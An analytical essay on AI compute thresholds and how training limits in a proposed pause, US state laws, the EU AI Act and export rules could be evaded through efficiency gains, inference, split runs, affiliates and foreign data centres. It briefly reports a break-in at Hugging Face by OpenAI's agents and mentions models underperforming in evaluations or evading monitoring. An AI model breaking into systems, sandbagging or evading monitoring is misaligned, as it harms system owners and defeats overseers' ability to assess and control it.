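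This matters immediately for the American state laws, which all use a threshold of 10²⁶. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" under California's SB 53 once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the threshold. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so a Claude model below 10²⁶ wouldn't need one, however capable it was. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had already left the 2026 Hugging Face incident, a break-in by OpenAI's agents, outside the rules. California will have a chance to fix this when it updates its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists yearly recommendations on those updates, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

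Anthropic supported SB 53 but now wants a compute threshold ten times lower. In *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that duties such as risk testing and outside evaluation should apply to developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP and who have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders cannot check this because rivals keep their figures secret.

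The financial test makes sense for a disclosure law because it spares small companies the paperwork, but it would be a bad fit for a pause. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train above 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations, as long as its research budget stayed below a billion dollars.

The table estimates how long better methods would take to bring a model of this kind within reach of the MIRI draft's limits, assuming it needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The tenfold rate is a guess at what heavily automated research might achieve.

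| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's ban) | Years until it needs only 10²² FLOP (the draft's free tier) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The right-hand column is less certain, because some improvements help large runs more than small ones and a model with few parameters can store only so much knowledge. But many Claude models start below 10²⁶, so they need a smaller reduction.

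Scher and colleagues accept the basic point. They expect models trained at their limit to be more capable than today's, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement takes effect, because algorithms and data will probably have improved. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs.

### Limiting prediction error instead of compute

One way to deal with better methods is to limit what training achieves instead of how much compute it uses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error after pretraining, along with other measurements. They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If a better algorithm lowered the loss, the developer would reach the limit sooner,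 however little compute the run used.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but objected that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives the numbers behind the objection, which come from a composite capability score.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
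|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, and that much of the 22-point difference in capability between them came from reinforcement learning.

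A developer could also game the measured loss. Kaplan argues that changes to training could make it worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Compute is harder to game, since a developer can't easily make a trillion trillion operations look like fewer.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that if only pre-training had a limit, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that stray from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly drawn limit could therefore increase risk by moving work from a safer kind of training into a riskier one.

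Both companies are discussing ways to slow down, not a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His objection would also apply to a pause on pre-training alone.

### Using more compute when the model answers

Inference is the computing a model does when somebody uses it. A developer can train a smaller model and recover some of the lost performance by letting it work longer on each question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or producing many answers and picking one.

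Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The returns diminish steadily, so saving a second factor of 100 takes a far larger increase in inference than saving the first.

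To see what this means in practice, compare a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and one trained with 10²⁴, the level of the MIRI draft's ban. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the 6ND formula gives them about 910 billion and 91 billion parameters. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an ordinary 1,000-token answer from the large model takes:

2 × (9.1 × 10¹¹) × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

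Suppose the small model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer to match the large one. That is 1.8 × 10¹⁷ to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough for the small model to write one million to ten million tokens per question. The 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the developer saved in training would cover roughly 550 million answers at the lower figure and 55 million at the higher one.

A company with a popular chatbot could get through that many in a few days, so it would be better off training the large model. A research group that wants good answers to a hundred thousand hard questions would save almost the whole amount. It wouldn't need much hardware either. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume for training, 16 H100s could answer about 750 to 7,500 such questions a day. The real number is probably several times lower, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train. The exchange is therefore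 most attractive for the uses of most concern under a pause, such as research into better AI.

Moving compute into inference works only for some tasks. When a program can check answers, the developer can generate thousands and keep one that passes. Otherwise, the developer may have to choose the most common answer, which can be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost certainly win the vote. If the percentages are swapped, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Extra thinking also doesn't supply missing facts unless the model can look them up.

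Tools weaken that last limit. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, and that Claude Code made an ordinary Claude model a far more capable programmer by connecting it to tools and databases. Neither improvement required more training compute. Reinforcement learning has also made recent models better at using long reasoning, so an exchange rate measured on older models may understate what extra inference can now do.

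None of the main threshold laws counts inference of this kind. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging voluntary regime, and found that none of them addresses it. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois count training and later modifications. The partial exception is the EU's Recital 111, which counts inference when the output becomes training data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that governments were still writing rules on the assumption that better models would come from larger pre-training runs, while the companies were already turning to inference.

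Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account when calculating a threshold. This is difficult because the amount of inference depends on how the model is used. A customer can decide next year to run the same weights for a thousand times longer. Any discount for inference would therefore have to apply to every model, which is the same as lowering the threshold. With the hundredfold saving, the EU's threshold would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²³.

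The alternative is to supervise how people use models. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But none is adequate against a capable state that operates the model itself. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune away any safeguards built into the model. Checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking training runs does.

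The MIRI draft's limit on hardware partly restricts moving compute into uncounted work. Monitors at a declared facility check whether its chips are training new models or running existing ones, and the draft is meant to preserve ordinary use of existing models. A facility with 10,000 chips could therefore run an old model at enormous length, unless the coalition decided that some uses, such as designing better training methods, were unacceptable. Anyone below the 16-chip limit could do the same on a small scale without supervision.

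### Compute around the edges of a run

Developers also use compute on work that supports training but isn't part of the model's own run. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model often scores the answers. Epoch AI says that building one takes a lot of compute, since a company may generate and grade millions of responses, and that current rules count none of this compute. The scoring can matter a great deal; OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a robust "universal verifier".

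Generating synthetic training data also takes compute that some rules do not count. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data with the stronger GPT-4o took the equivalent of about 25% of the pre-training compute, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Biden's order, unlike the EU's recital, left that compute out. Newer practices are harder to classify. The Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained in practice environments that other models had designed, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. A drafter could count the compute used for that design work, but it would be a poor guide to how much the model learned from the environments.

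These omissions are small compared with a chain of a hundred runs. Adding 25% would take a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP just past the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban, but it would make no difference to most runs. Experiments are a bigger problem because they produce knowledge.

Sixteen H100s can do one training run of 10²² FLOP in about a week. In the same week they could train a hundred models of about 0.9 billion parameters, using 10²⁰ FLOP each, to find out which learning algorithm or data mixture works best. Each run is exempt under the MIRI draft. An inspector might argue that the hundred runs form a hyperparameter search, which the draft treats as a single run, but even then the total would be exempt if the developer dropped one of them.

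A developer needs to carry only the training recipe from these models to a later, larger one. Cumulative counting adds up the compute behind a set of weights, so it would not ordinarily include experiments whose weights the developer threw away. The developer could use the recipe in a licensed run next month or save it until the pause ends. If permitted experiments kept methods improving threefold a year through a three-year pause, the first large run afterwards would perform like one that used the old methods and 27 times as much compute. According to Lorica, Anthropic makes a similar point about limits on pre-training, which is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

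### Runs exempt because of their purpose

The MIRI draft exempts purposes such as safety evaluations and medical technology, but the same training can serve both an exempt purpose and a forbidden one. There are good reasons for the exemptions. For example, a pause meant to give safety research time to catch up would fail if it stopped that research.

Evaluation, for example, often involves fine-tuning. To find out what a model could do if misused, evaluators can't rely on prompting alone, because the model may refuse or underperform. They therefore train it to comply and to perform as well as it can. If they do this properly, the resulting checkpoint is more capable and less likely to refuse than the original.

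Safety research has the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to shape a model's behaviour, is a standard way to align a model with human preferences, but companies also use it to turn a raw text predictor into a product people will pay for. Pistillo and Villalobos describe instruction tuning, a closely related technique, as essential for bringing out a model's capabilities. A safety team might also build a verifier to catch dishonest reasoning, which another team could then use as a reward model to train better reasoning.

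The risk from a medical exemption depends on how the drafters define it. A model trained only on X-ray images won't learn to write software, whatever its developer intends. A text model for doctors has to learn language first, and most of that learning applies outside medicine. An exemption defined by the permitted data is therefore much harder to abuse than one defined by the intended use.

A developer who invents a better algorithm and uses it to train a stronger model under the limit is acting lawfully and hasn't misdescribed anything. If the model is too capable, the limit was set in the wrong place. It is evasion, however, to knowingly make a false statement, such as registering a general-purpose run as medical research. Anthropic's framework would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about required evaluations and disclosures, and a pause could apply a similar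 rule to registrations.

Most cases will probably fall between those two, with a developer that wants a medical model and is also glad to have a general one. Penalties for lying won't apply to this developer, because its registration is true. An inspector would do better to ask whether the developer would still pay for the run if it could use the weights only for medicine. A developer that needs $2 million of compute for a diagnostic tool should be able to say yes, and an objection would suggest that the medical use alone doesn't justify the run.

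### Technique lists, capability tests and limits on reuse

For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft allows only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors can read the code, this stops a developer from using a better algorithm until the technical body has accepted it. The list also applies to runs for exempt purposes, so a medical run would have to use the same approved methods as any other.

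Techniques are hard to define. Engineers adjust learning rates, data mixtures and network layouts all the time, and a hundred small changes can add up to a large gain even if none of them looks like a new method. A list strict enough to catch such gains would also delay harmless work over minor changes. The list also doesn't apply below 10²² FLOP, where developers report nothing. Below that threshold, the draft relies on its separate restrictions on research, which the coalition would enforce through interviews and whistleblowers.

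Capability tests measure the finished model, so the result doesn't depend on how the developer describes the training, or on whether the model's ability came from compute, a clever algorithm or a mislabelled run. An early version of California's SB 1047, from May 2024, tried to write something similar into law. It covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would have kept up with better methods automatically, but legislators replaced it before the final version. In his veto message, Governor Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks.

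The EU's approach is closer to a capability test than its compute threshold suggests, because crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the legal criterion, which is having "high-impact capabilities". The Commission can change the threshold to reflect algorithmic improvements and add benchmarks alongside it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with the American bills, which use higher thresholds and mostly can't cover a smaller model directly. Anthropic's framework also allows for a capability threshold later, once dangerous models need less compute.

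A model can be tested only after at least some of its training, which is a problem for a rule meant to prevent the model from being built. The MIRI draft reduces this problem by letting inspectors request checkpoints and stop a run partway. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. The same weights may look harmless when limited to 500 tokens but alarming with tools and ten million tokens. A careful tester would need to use as much inference as a determined user could afford, and that amount rises as chips get cheaper. Kaplan would also track how well models can evade monitoring, since a model that hides its ability could make every other test misleading.

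Limits on reuse work best for exempt runs. A coalition could require that weights from an evaluation never leave the facility, that a medical model serve only medical users, or that nobody train either model further or use its outputs to train another. These conditions remove most of the reason to mislabel a run, because the developer doesn't get a general-purpose model from it. But they can't restrict what researchers learn. A researcher who discovers during a safety project that a certain data mixture doubles efficiency will still know it on the next project.

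### Does this make compute limits pointless?

Some people drew that conclusion from McCandlish's statement. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One of these, Plan A, would make all algorithmic progress public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use it. If a frontier model needs less compute than assumed, smaller, unwatched clusters become dangerous sooner. Another participant in the thread expected that secret projects would be easier than Plan A allows for, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

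Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. McCandlish spoke of most Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the methods of 2026 have since made training about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning holds up. That much compute is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 16 H100s would need about 200 years to do it. McCandlish's statement discredits 10²⁶ as a threshold, but it doesn't show that a threshold of 10²⁴ would fail today.

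Epoch AI defends compute thresholds partly on the grounds that Heim gave, and adds that the best models will probably continue to come from near the top of the spending range. A threshold can therefore identify models that deserve a closer look, even if it predicts their abilities badly. Pairing it with capability tests works well for this purpose, but does not address a capable model that ends up in a pre-authorized class.

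The coalition could lower the limits as methods improve, and the MIRI draft allows it to. If methods improve threefold a year, the coalition would have to cut the limits by two-thirds each year to offset the improvement. After four years, training runs above about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP would need permission. A single H100 can do that much computation in a day and a half, so university courses would need permission for their coursework. After ten years, the ban would begin at 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the same chip can do in less than five hours.

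Scher and colleagues envision a halt that could last decades. Over a few years, lowering the limits could probably offset better methods without burdening ordinary users too much. Over decades, it could do so only if restrictions on research slowed the improvement in methods. Those restrictions depend on what researchers tell inspectors rather than on anything a chip records.

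## What if the work is spread over affiliates, contractors and countries?

Lowering a limit does little if a developer can get a second allowance by setting up a second company. Suppose drafters close the gap in the MIRI draft by letting each developer use 10²² FLOP a year without permission, however many runs it does. A lone developer would then need a hundred years to put 10²⁴ FLOP into one model. Four companies that pass a checkpoint along would need 25. If each national authority counts only the training on its own soil, every company also gets a fresh allowance in every country where it rents chips:

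permitted total = limit × companies × countries

Twenty companies that each train in five countries have 100 allowances, which legally let them reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year. The work would still take two years on 16 H100s, because each step has to wait for the previous step's checkpoint. A per-customer limit at cloud providers can be evaded in the same way, unless the providers know which customers are connected.

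The US government deliberately let separate allowances add up in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped the computing power that many countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, explained in an FAQ that a company with its own authorisation would get a separate allocation in its host country, and that its chips would no longer count toward the country's allocation. If three companies in a country qualified, the real ceiling was the country's allocation plus three more. The government intended to vet those companies first, whereas developers get their allowances under a pre-authorized class without being vetted.

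### Who is the developer?

Take a parent company, Alder, with two subsidiaries, Birch and Cedar, and an outside contractor. Each trains the model for a while and passes on the checkpoint.

| Step | Who trains | FLOP added | Running total | Who might be the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 4 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | Alder |
| 2 | Birch | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | Birch, or Alder if it ordered the work |
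| 3 | Cedar | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Cedar, or Alder |
| 4 | Contractor | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The contractor, or Alder as the paying client |

The model passes California's threshold of 10²⁶ at step 3, but it is hard to say who passed it. To be a frontier developer under SB 53, a person must have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model. None of the four companies used even half that much. The state's attorney general could argue that Alder started the training and intended the whole 1.2 × 10²⁶ from the beginning. That argument is strong if Alder planned the project, but weak if Birch decided by itself to continue from a checkpoint that Alder had finished with.

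Like the New York and Illinois acts, SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million test for its heavier duties but leaves open whether to pool their compute. Cedar can't escape those duties by having no sales of its own. The contractor isn't an affiliate, because Alder pays it but doesn't control it.

The EU's AI Act handles this example better. It places its duties on the provider, which Article 3 defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. With the table's figures divided by ten to fit the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. If Alder releases the finished model, it is the provider, and the full total counts because the Commission's guidelines include work that others do on the provider's behalf.

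But this definition depends on a release, and Alder might keep the model for its own engineers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act, and points out that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in at Hugging Face. Recital 97 leaves out a company's own model only if the use is purely internal, isn't essential to a product or service for others, and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might well fail that test. But lawyers would be arguing about that after the training had finished, when it would be too late for a pause.

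The MIRI draft requires each participating government to stop prohibited training by anyone in its jurisdiction, so for a run above 10²⁴ FLOP it makes no difference whether Alder, Cedar or the contractor is the developer. The developer's identity does matter for small runs, because if the four companies each do one run of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, none of them has to report anything, and no government has a reason to find out that they are related.

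The problem is worse when the work crosses borders. If Alder is American, Birch is Malaysian and the chips are in Brazil, three governments have some claim to supervise the work, and each might reasonably expect another to do it. A pause agreement could avoid this by making each government responsible both for training on its territory and for training by its companies abroad. Some runs would then have two supervisors, which is inconvenient but better than having none.

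### Joint ventures, acquisitions and purchased checkpoints

Companies also share ownership, buy one another and sell each other models, often for reasons that have nothing to do with a compute limit.

| Case | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint venture | Owners' revenue counts only if they control the venture | Whoever releases the model is the provider | Governments must stop banned runs; unclear which one leads |
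| Acquisition | Buyer becomes an affiliate, so its revenue counts | Compute stays with the model when its owner changes | New owner makes no difference; unclear whether earlier runs count |
| Purchased checkpoint | Unclear whether a buyer that used little compute itself is a frontier developer | Buyer becomes a provider above a third of the original compute | Limits apply to the buyer's own run |

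Two companies with revenue of $400 million each might each own half of a laboratory. If both control it, the group's revenue is at least $800 million and the heavier Californian duties apply. If neither does, the laboratory is a firm with no revenue and no affiliates. Lawyers could argue for either answer, depending on board seats and vetoes. Three equal owners would find it even easier to deny control.

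An acquisition during a training run makes it unclear when to measure the developer's size. A small laboratory might start a large run in March, make the decisions that matter under the law, and sell itself to a much larger company in June, before the model is ready. A purchase of the weights alone is even harder to classify, because the buyer may not get the training records. It would then have to estimate how much compute the seller used, or take the seller's word for it.

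California's vetoed SB 1047 defined a person to include a group of persons acting in concert, which would help with several of these cases. Under a pause, that wording would let a regulator treat Alder, its subsidiaries and the contractor as one developer without deciding who controls whom. It would not group together strangers who build on the same public model, since they aren't acting together. But the regulator would have to prove that the companies had coordinated, and it would start with no records of runs too small to report.

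### Training on rented computers abroad

A developer can train in another country without a subsidiary there by renting chips and sending the work over the internet. Chinese AI companies did this for years under American export controls, which restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not using them remotely from China. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations. The bureau repeated this conclusion in 2014.

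华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese report from August 2026, describes developers' approach as "train abroad, run at home". They did their heavy training in Southeast Asian data centres and answered users' questions, which takes less computing power, in China. Renting was usually lawful, but it became illegal if the customer was on an American blacklist and had no permission, hid its real owner behind a shell company, or smuggled the chips home. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, contracted data-centre capacity grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts.

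Then Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came close to the best American ones. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's top model and of training on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. By August the bureau had reportedly begun to investigate rentals like this.

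The restriction is an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which binds companies before the public has commented on it. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its central provision, a new section of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.24), requires a supplier to get a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries a significant amount of computing power. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

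The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

This rule identifies the responsible company more thoroughly than the AI laws do. It applies based on the customer's ultimate parent, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" such a company, directly or indirectly, which should also include computing power a contractor uses to train a model on the company's behalf. If Alder were Chinese, all four steps in the table would count as Chinese work.

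Its threshold is easier to get around. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed MIRI's researchers assume, that many chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days and 10²⁶ in a little over four years. The American rule makes it slow to train a model at today's frontier in one data centre, but it would not stop a developer from exceeding the much lower limit above which the MIRI draft bans training.

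The count applies to one data centre, or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A developer that rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies could argue that the sites aren't linked, even if they exchange model updates every few hours. The bureau could reply that ten sites training one model are sharing a workload. If the developer's argument won, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months, plus any time lost to the inefficiency of spreading the work. The bureau's explanation of the rule also refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, so it is not entirely clear whether two Chinese customers in one building share an allowance or have one each. The bureau could use the comment period to settle both points.

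A simpler gap is that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). The rule controls exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip installed in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act would go further and treat remote access as equivalent to an export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but in early December *No Red Flags* still listed it as upcoming legislation.

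### What losing foreign computers costs a developer

Chinese companies evidently expected the restriction to hurt them. A week before it took effect, several were rushing to rent Nvidia capacity outside China, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost all overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but people familiar with the plans said the new rule could delay it into 2027.

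These are forecasts from anonymous insiders, and Z.AI's delay began earlier, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. But under the Moonshot estimate, losing every foreign data centre would only roughly halve the company's pace, since it could still train on chips in China. Developers also adapt. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says can match models three or four times as large. A pause that closed foreign data centres but not domestic ones would probably also slow developers and lead them to work harder on efficiency.

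The effect on the countries that host the chips has been quicker. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour. That fits a sudden loss of Chinese customers, but one price over one month is weak evidence.

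### Countries outside an agreement

A country that stayed out of a pause could offer developers legal permission to train, electricity, a place to register a company, and freedom from inspectors. Malaysia is a mild present-day example. Satariano and Wu (2026) report in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* that American and Chinese technology giants are spending billions of dollars on data centres there and testing the limits of US chip restrictions. Malaysia isn't defying any treaty, but it shows how fast an industry can grow in a country that companies from both the US and China can use.

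A holdout country wouldn't need a large AI industry to matter. About 3,200 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at MIRI's assumed speed, and would have cost around $100 million in 2025. If Johor's contracted capacity were filled with H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each with servers and cooling, it would hold roughly 1.6 million of them, and a holdout would need only 0.2% of that number. Export controls can stop a country from buying more chips, but they don't affect the chips it already has when the pause begins.

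Scher and colleagues therefore argue that a halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer might take a couple of years. The incentive to stay out of the halt also grows as more countries join, because a country can't charge developers much for permission to train frontier models when fifty others allow it, but could charge a great deal if it were the only one left.

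The draft addresses this with rewards and threats. Countries that join would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face economic sanctions, visa bans and a cutoff of chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would also "disrupt" dangerous projects if it had to. The chip cutoff is the most credible of these threats, because only a few companies in a few countries can make advanced chips, and most of those countries would probably be members.

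The November rule gives some idea of how such threats work. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system, and that companies involved could be blacklisted. Within days, the Business Times reported that Malaysia would put its data centres on alert over blacklisted firms. But Malaysia sells a lot to the United States and wants more American chips, so it has more to lose than a country already under heavy sanctions. A country with a stock of chips and a government that badly wants a frontier model might accept the penalties.

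A coalition can also put pressure on developers through their customers. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider in the world that puts a model on the European market, and a pause agreement could similarly bar its members from buying access to models that a holdout had trained. This would badly hurt a business that depends on selling a chatbot, but it would have little effect on a government that wanted the model for its own army or laboratories.

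### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, proposed applying the rules to large AI companies rather than individual models. The companies would be identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in part that training compute had become a worse guide to what a model can do. Many of the risks also come from how a company works, such as how well it protects its weights and what it does with unreleased models.

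This would remove much of the reason to split the work within a group. If Alder and its subsidiaries spend enough between them, the duties apply to everything they train, including experiments, distilled students and chains of fine-tunes, regardless of who held the checkpoint at step 3. A company would also find it much harder to disguise a billion dollars of spending than to divide a training run.

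This approach can miss new or small firms, as can the spending test that Anthropic proposed. If an H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at the speed MIRI's researchers assume, training with 10²⁴ FLOP costs a little over $800,000. A start-up could therefore do hundreds of such runs in a year before its research spending reached Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion. A large company could also fund such a start-up, take too small a stake to control it, and buy the finished model. A pause would restrict the large companies, so an uncovered start-up could train models without competition from them.

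In a pause, a company-size test works better as an addition to the run-size test. California's heavier duties apply only to large companies with large models, so a developer can avoid them by keeping either one small. A pause could instead require review if either the run or the company is large. Alder's group would then need permission even for small runs, and the start-up would need it for a big one. The rule would still not cover small firms doing small runs or small firms sharing a big run. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s would slow both, because inspectors can count the chips in a building without first working out who owns them.

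## How have exporters used split shipments, shell companies and de minimis rules?

American export control combines individual licences with standing permissions, as a pause probably would. An exporter normally applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence to send a controlled product abroad. But an exporter who meets the conditions of a licence exception can ship without applying. Counsel Stack's *License Exceptions* lists 29 sections in the part of the export regulations that covers these exceptions, including ones on low-value shipments, temporary exports and replacement parts.

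BIS also exempts some activities because of their purpose. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing abroad doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same security threat. But chips that train a recommender can also train a language model, so a data centre's operator has to know what its customer is actually doing. Inspectors would have the same problem with a medical exemption under the MIRI draft.

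### Splitting an order

The exception for low-value shipments, 15 CFR 740.3, closely resembles a rule that pre-authorizes small training runs. The government lists controlled goods by category, and many entries have a dollar limit. If the limit is $5,000, an exporter can fill a $4,000 order without a licence. *The LVS License Exception*, a law firm's guide, says that almost all countries are eligible destinations.

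A customer who wants $20,000 of parts might try to place four orders of $5,000. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bans this. An exporter may not split an order or misrepresent it as several, and neither exporters nor recipients may "structure or adjust orders" to meet the limits. The text BIS publishes also prohibits any use of the exception to evade licence requirements, and gives splitting and structuring as examples. Banking law has a similar ban for cash transactions.

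An exporter may still send an eligible order in several boxes. Splitting a $4,000 order into two shipments doesn't evade the limit, because the whole order is under it. The same principle would let a developer pause a small training run overnight and resume it from a checkpoint, as long as the whole run stayed under its own limit.

Read literally, the ban on adjusting orders in 740.3 also covers a customer who needs $6,000 of parts but orders only $4,900 to avoid the paperwork. The equivalent under an AI pause is a developer training a smaller model to stay under the limit. If drafters copied the wording of 740.3 into an AI agreement, they would ban this behaviour when they should encourage it.

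To prove that somebody structured orders, officials need evidence of intent. The regulation also has an annual cap that needs only addition. In any calendar year, the goods in one category that go to one recipient can't be worth more than twelve times the limit for a single order:

12 × $5,000 = $60,000

The same multiple would limit a developer in the MIRI draft's free tier to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. The developer would then need nine yearly allowances to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Without the cap, even 16 H100s would reach that total in two years. A developer could use one allowance in December and the next in January, but that would save less than two years.

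The cap applies separately to each category and each recipient, which makes it weaker than it looks. If an order includes goods from three categories, each with its own $5,000 limit, an exporter can ship up to $15,000 of goods without a licence. A training rule with separate allowances for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would likewise let developers add the allowances together.

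Each recipient has its own cap, so splitting an order among ten recipients also multiplies the limit by ten. The regulation restricts this by applying a separate cap to goods that pass through any one intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder acting for the buyers. The equivalent for training would be a cap on all the exempt runs that one cloud provider hosts. That would be crude, since a large provider has thousands of unconnected customers.

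The ban on splitting shows that officials expected exporters to try it, but not how often they do. AI chip smugglers have little use for the exception because one H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, six times the limit in the example.

### A yearly allowance of AI chips

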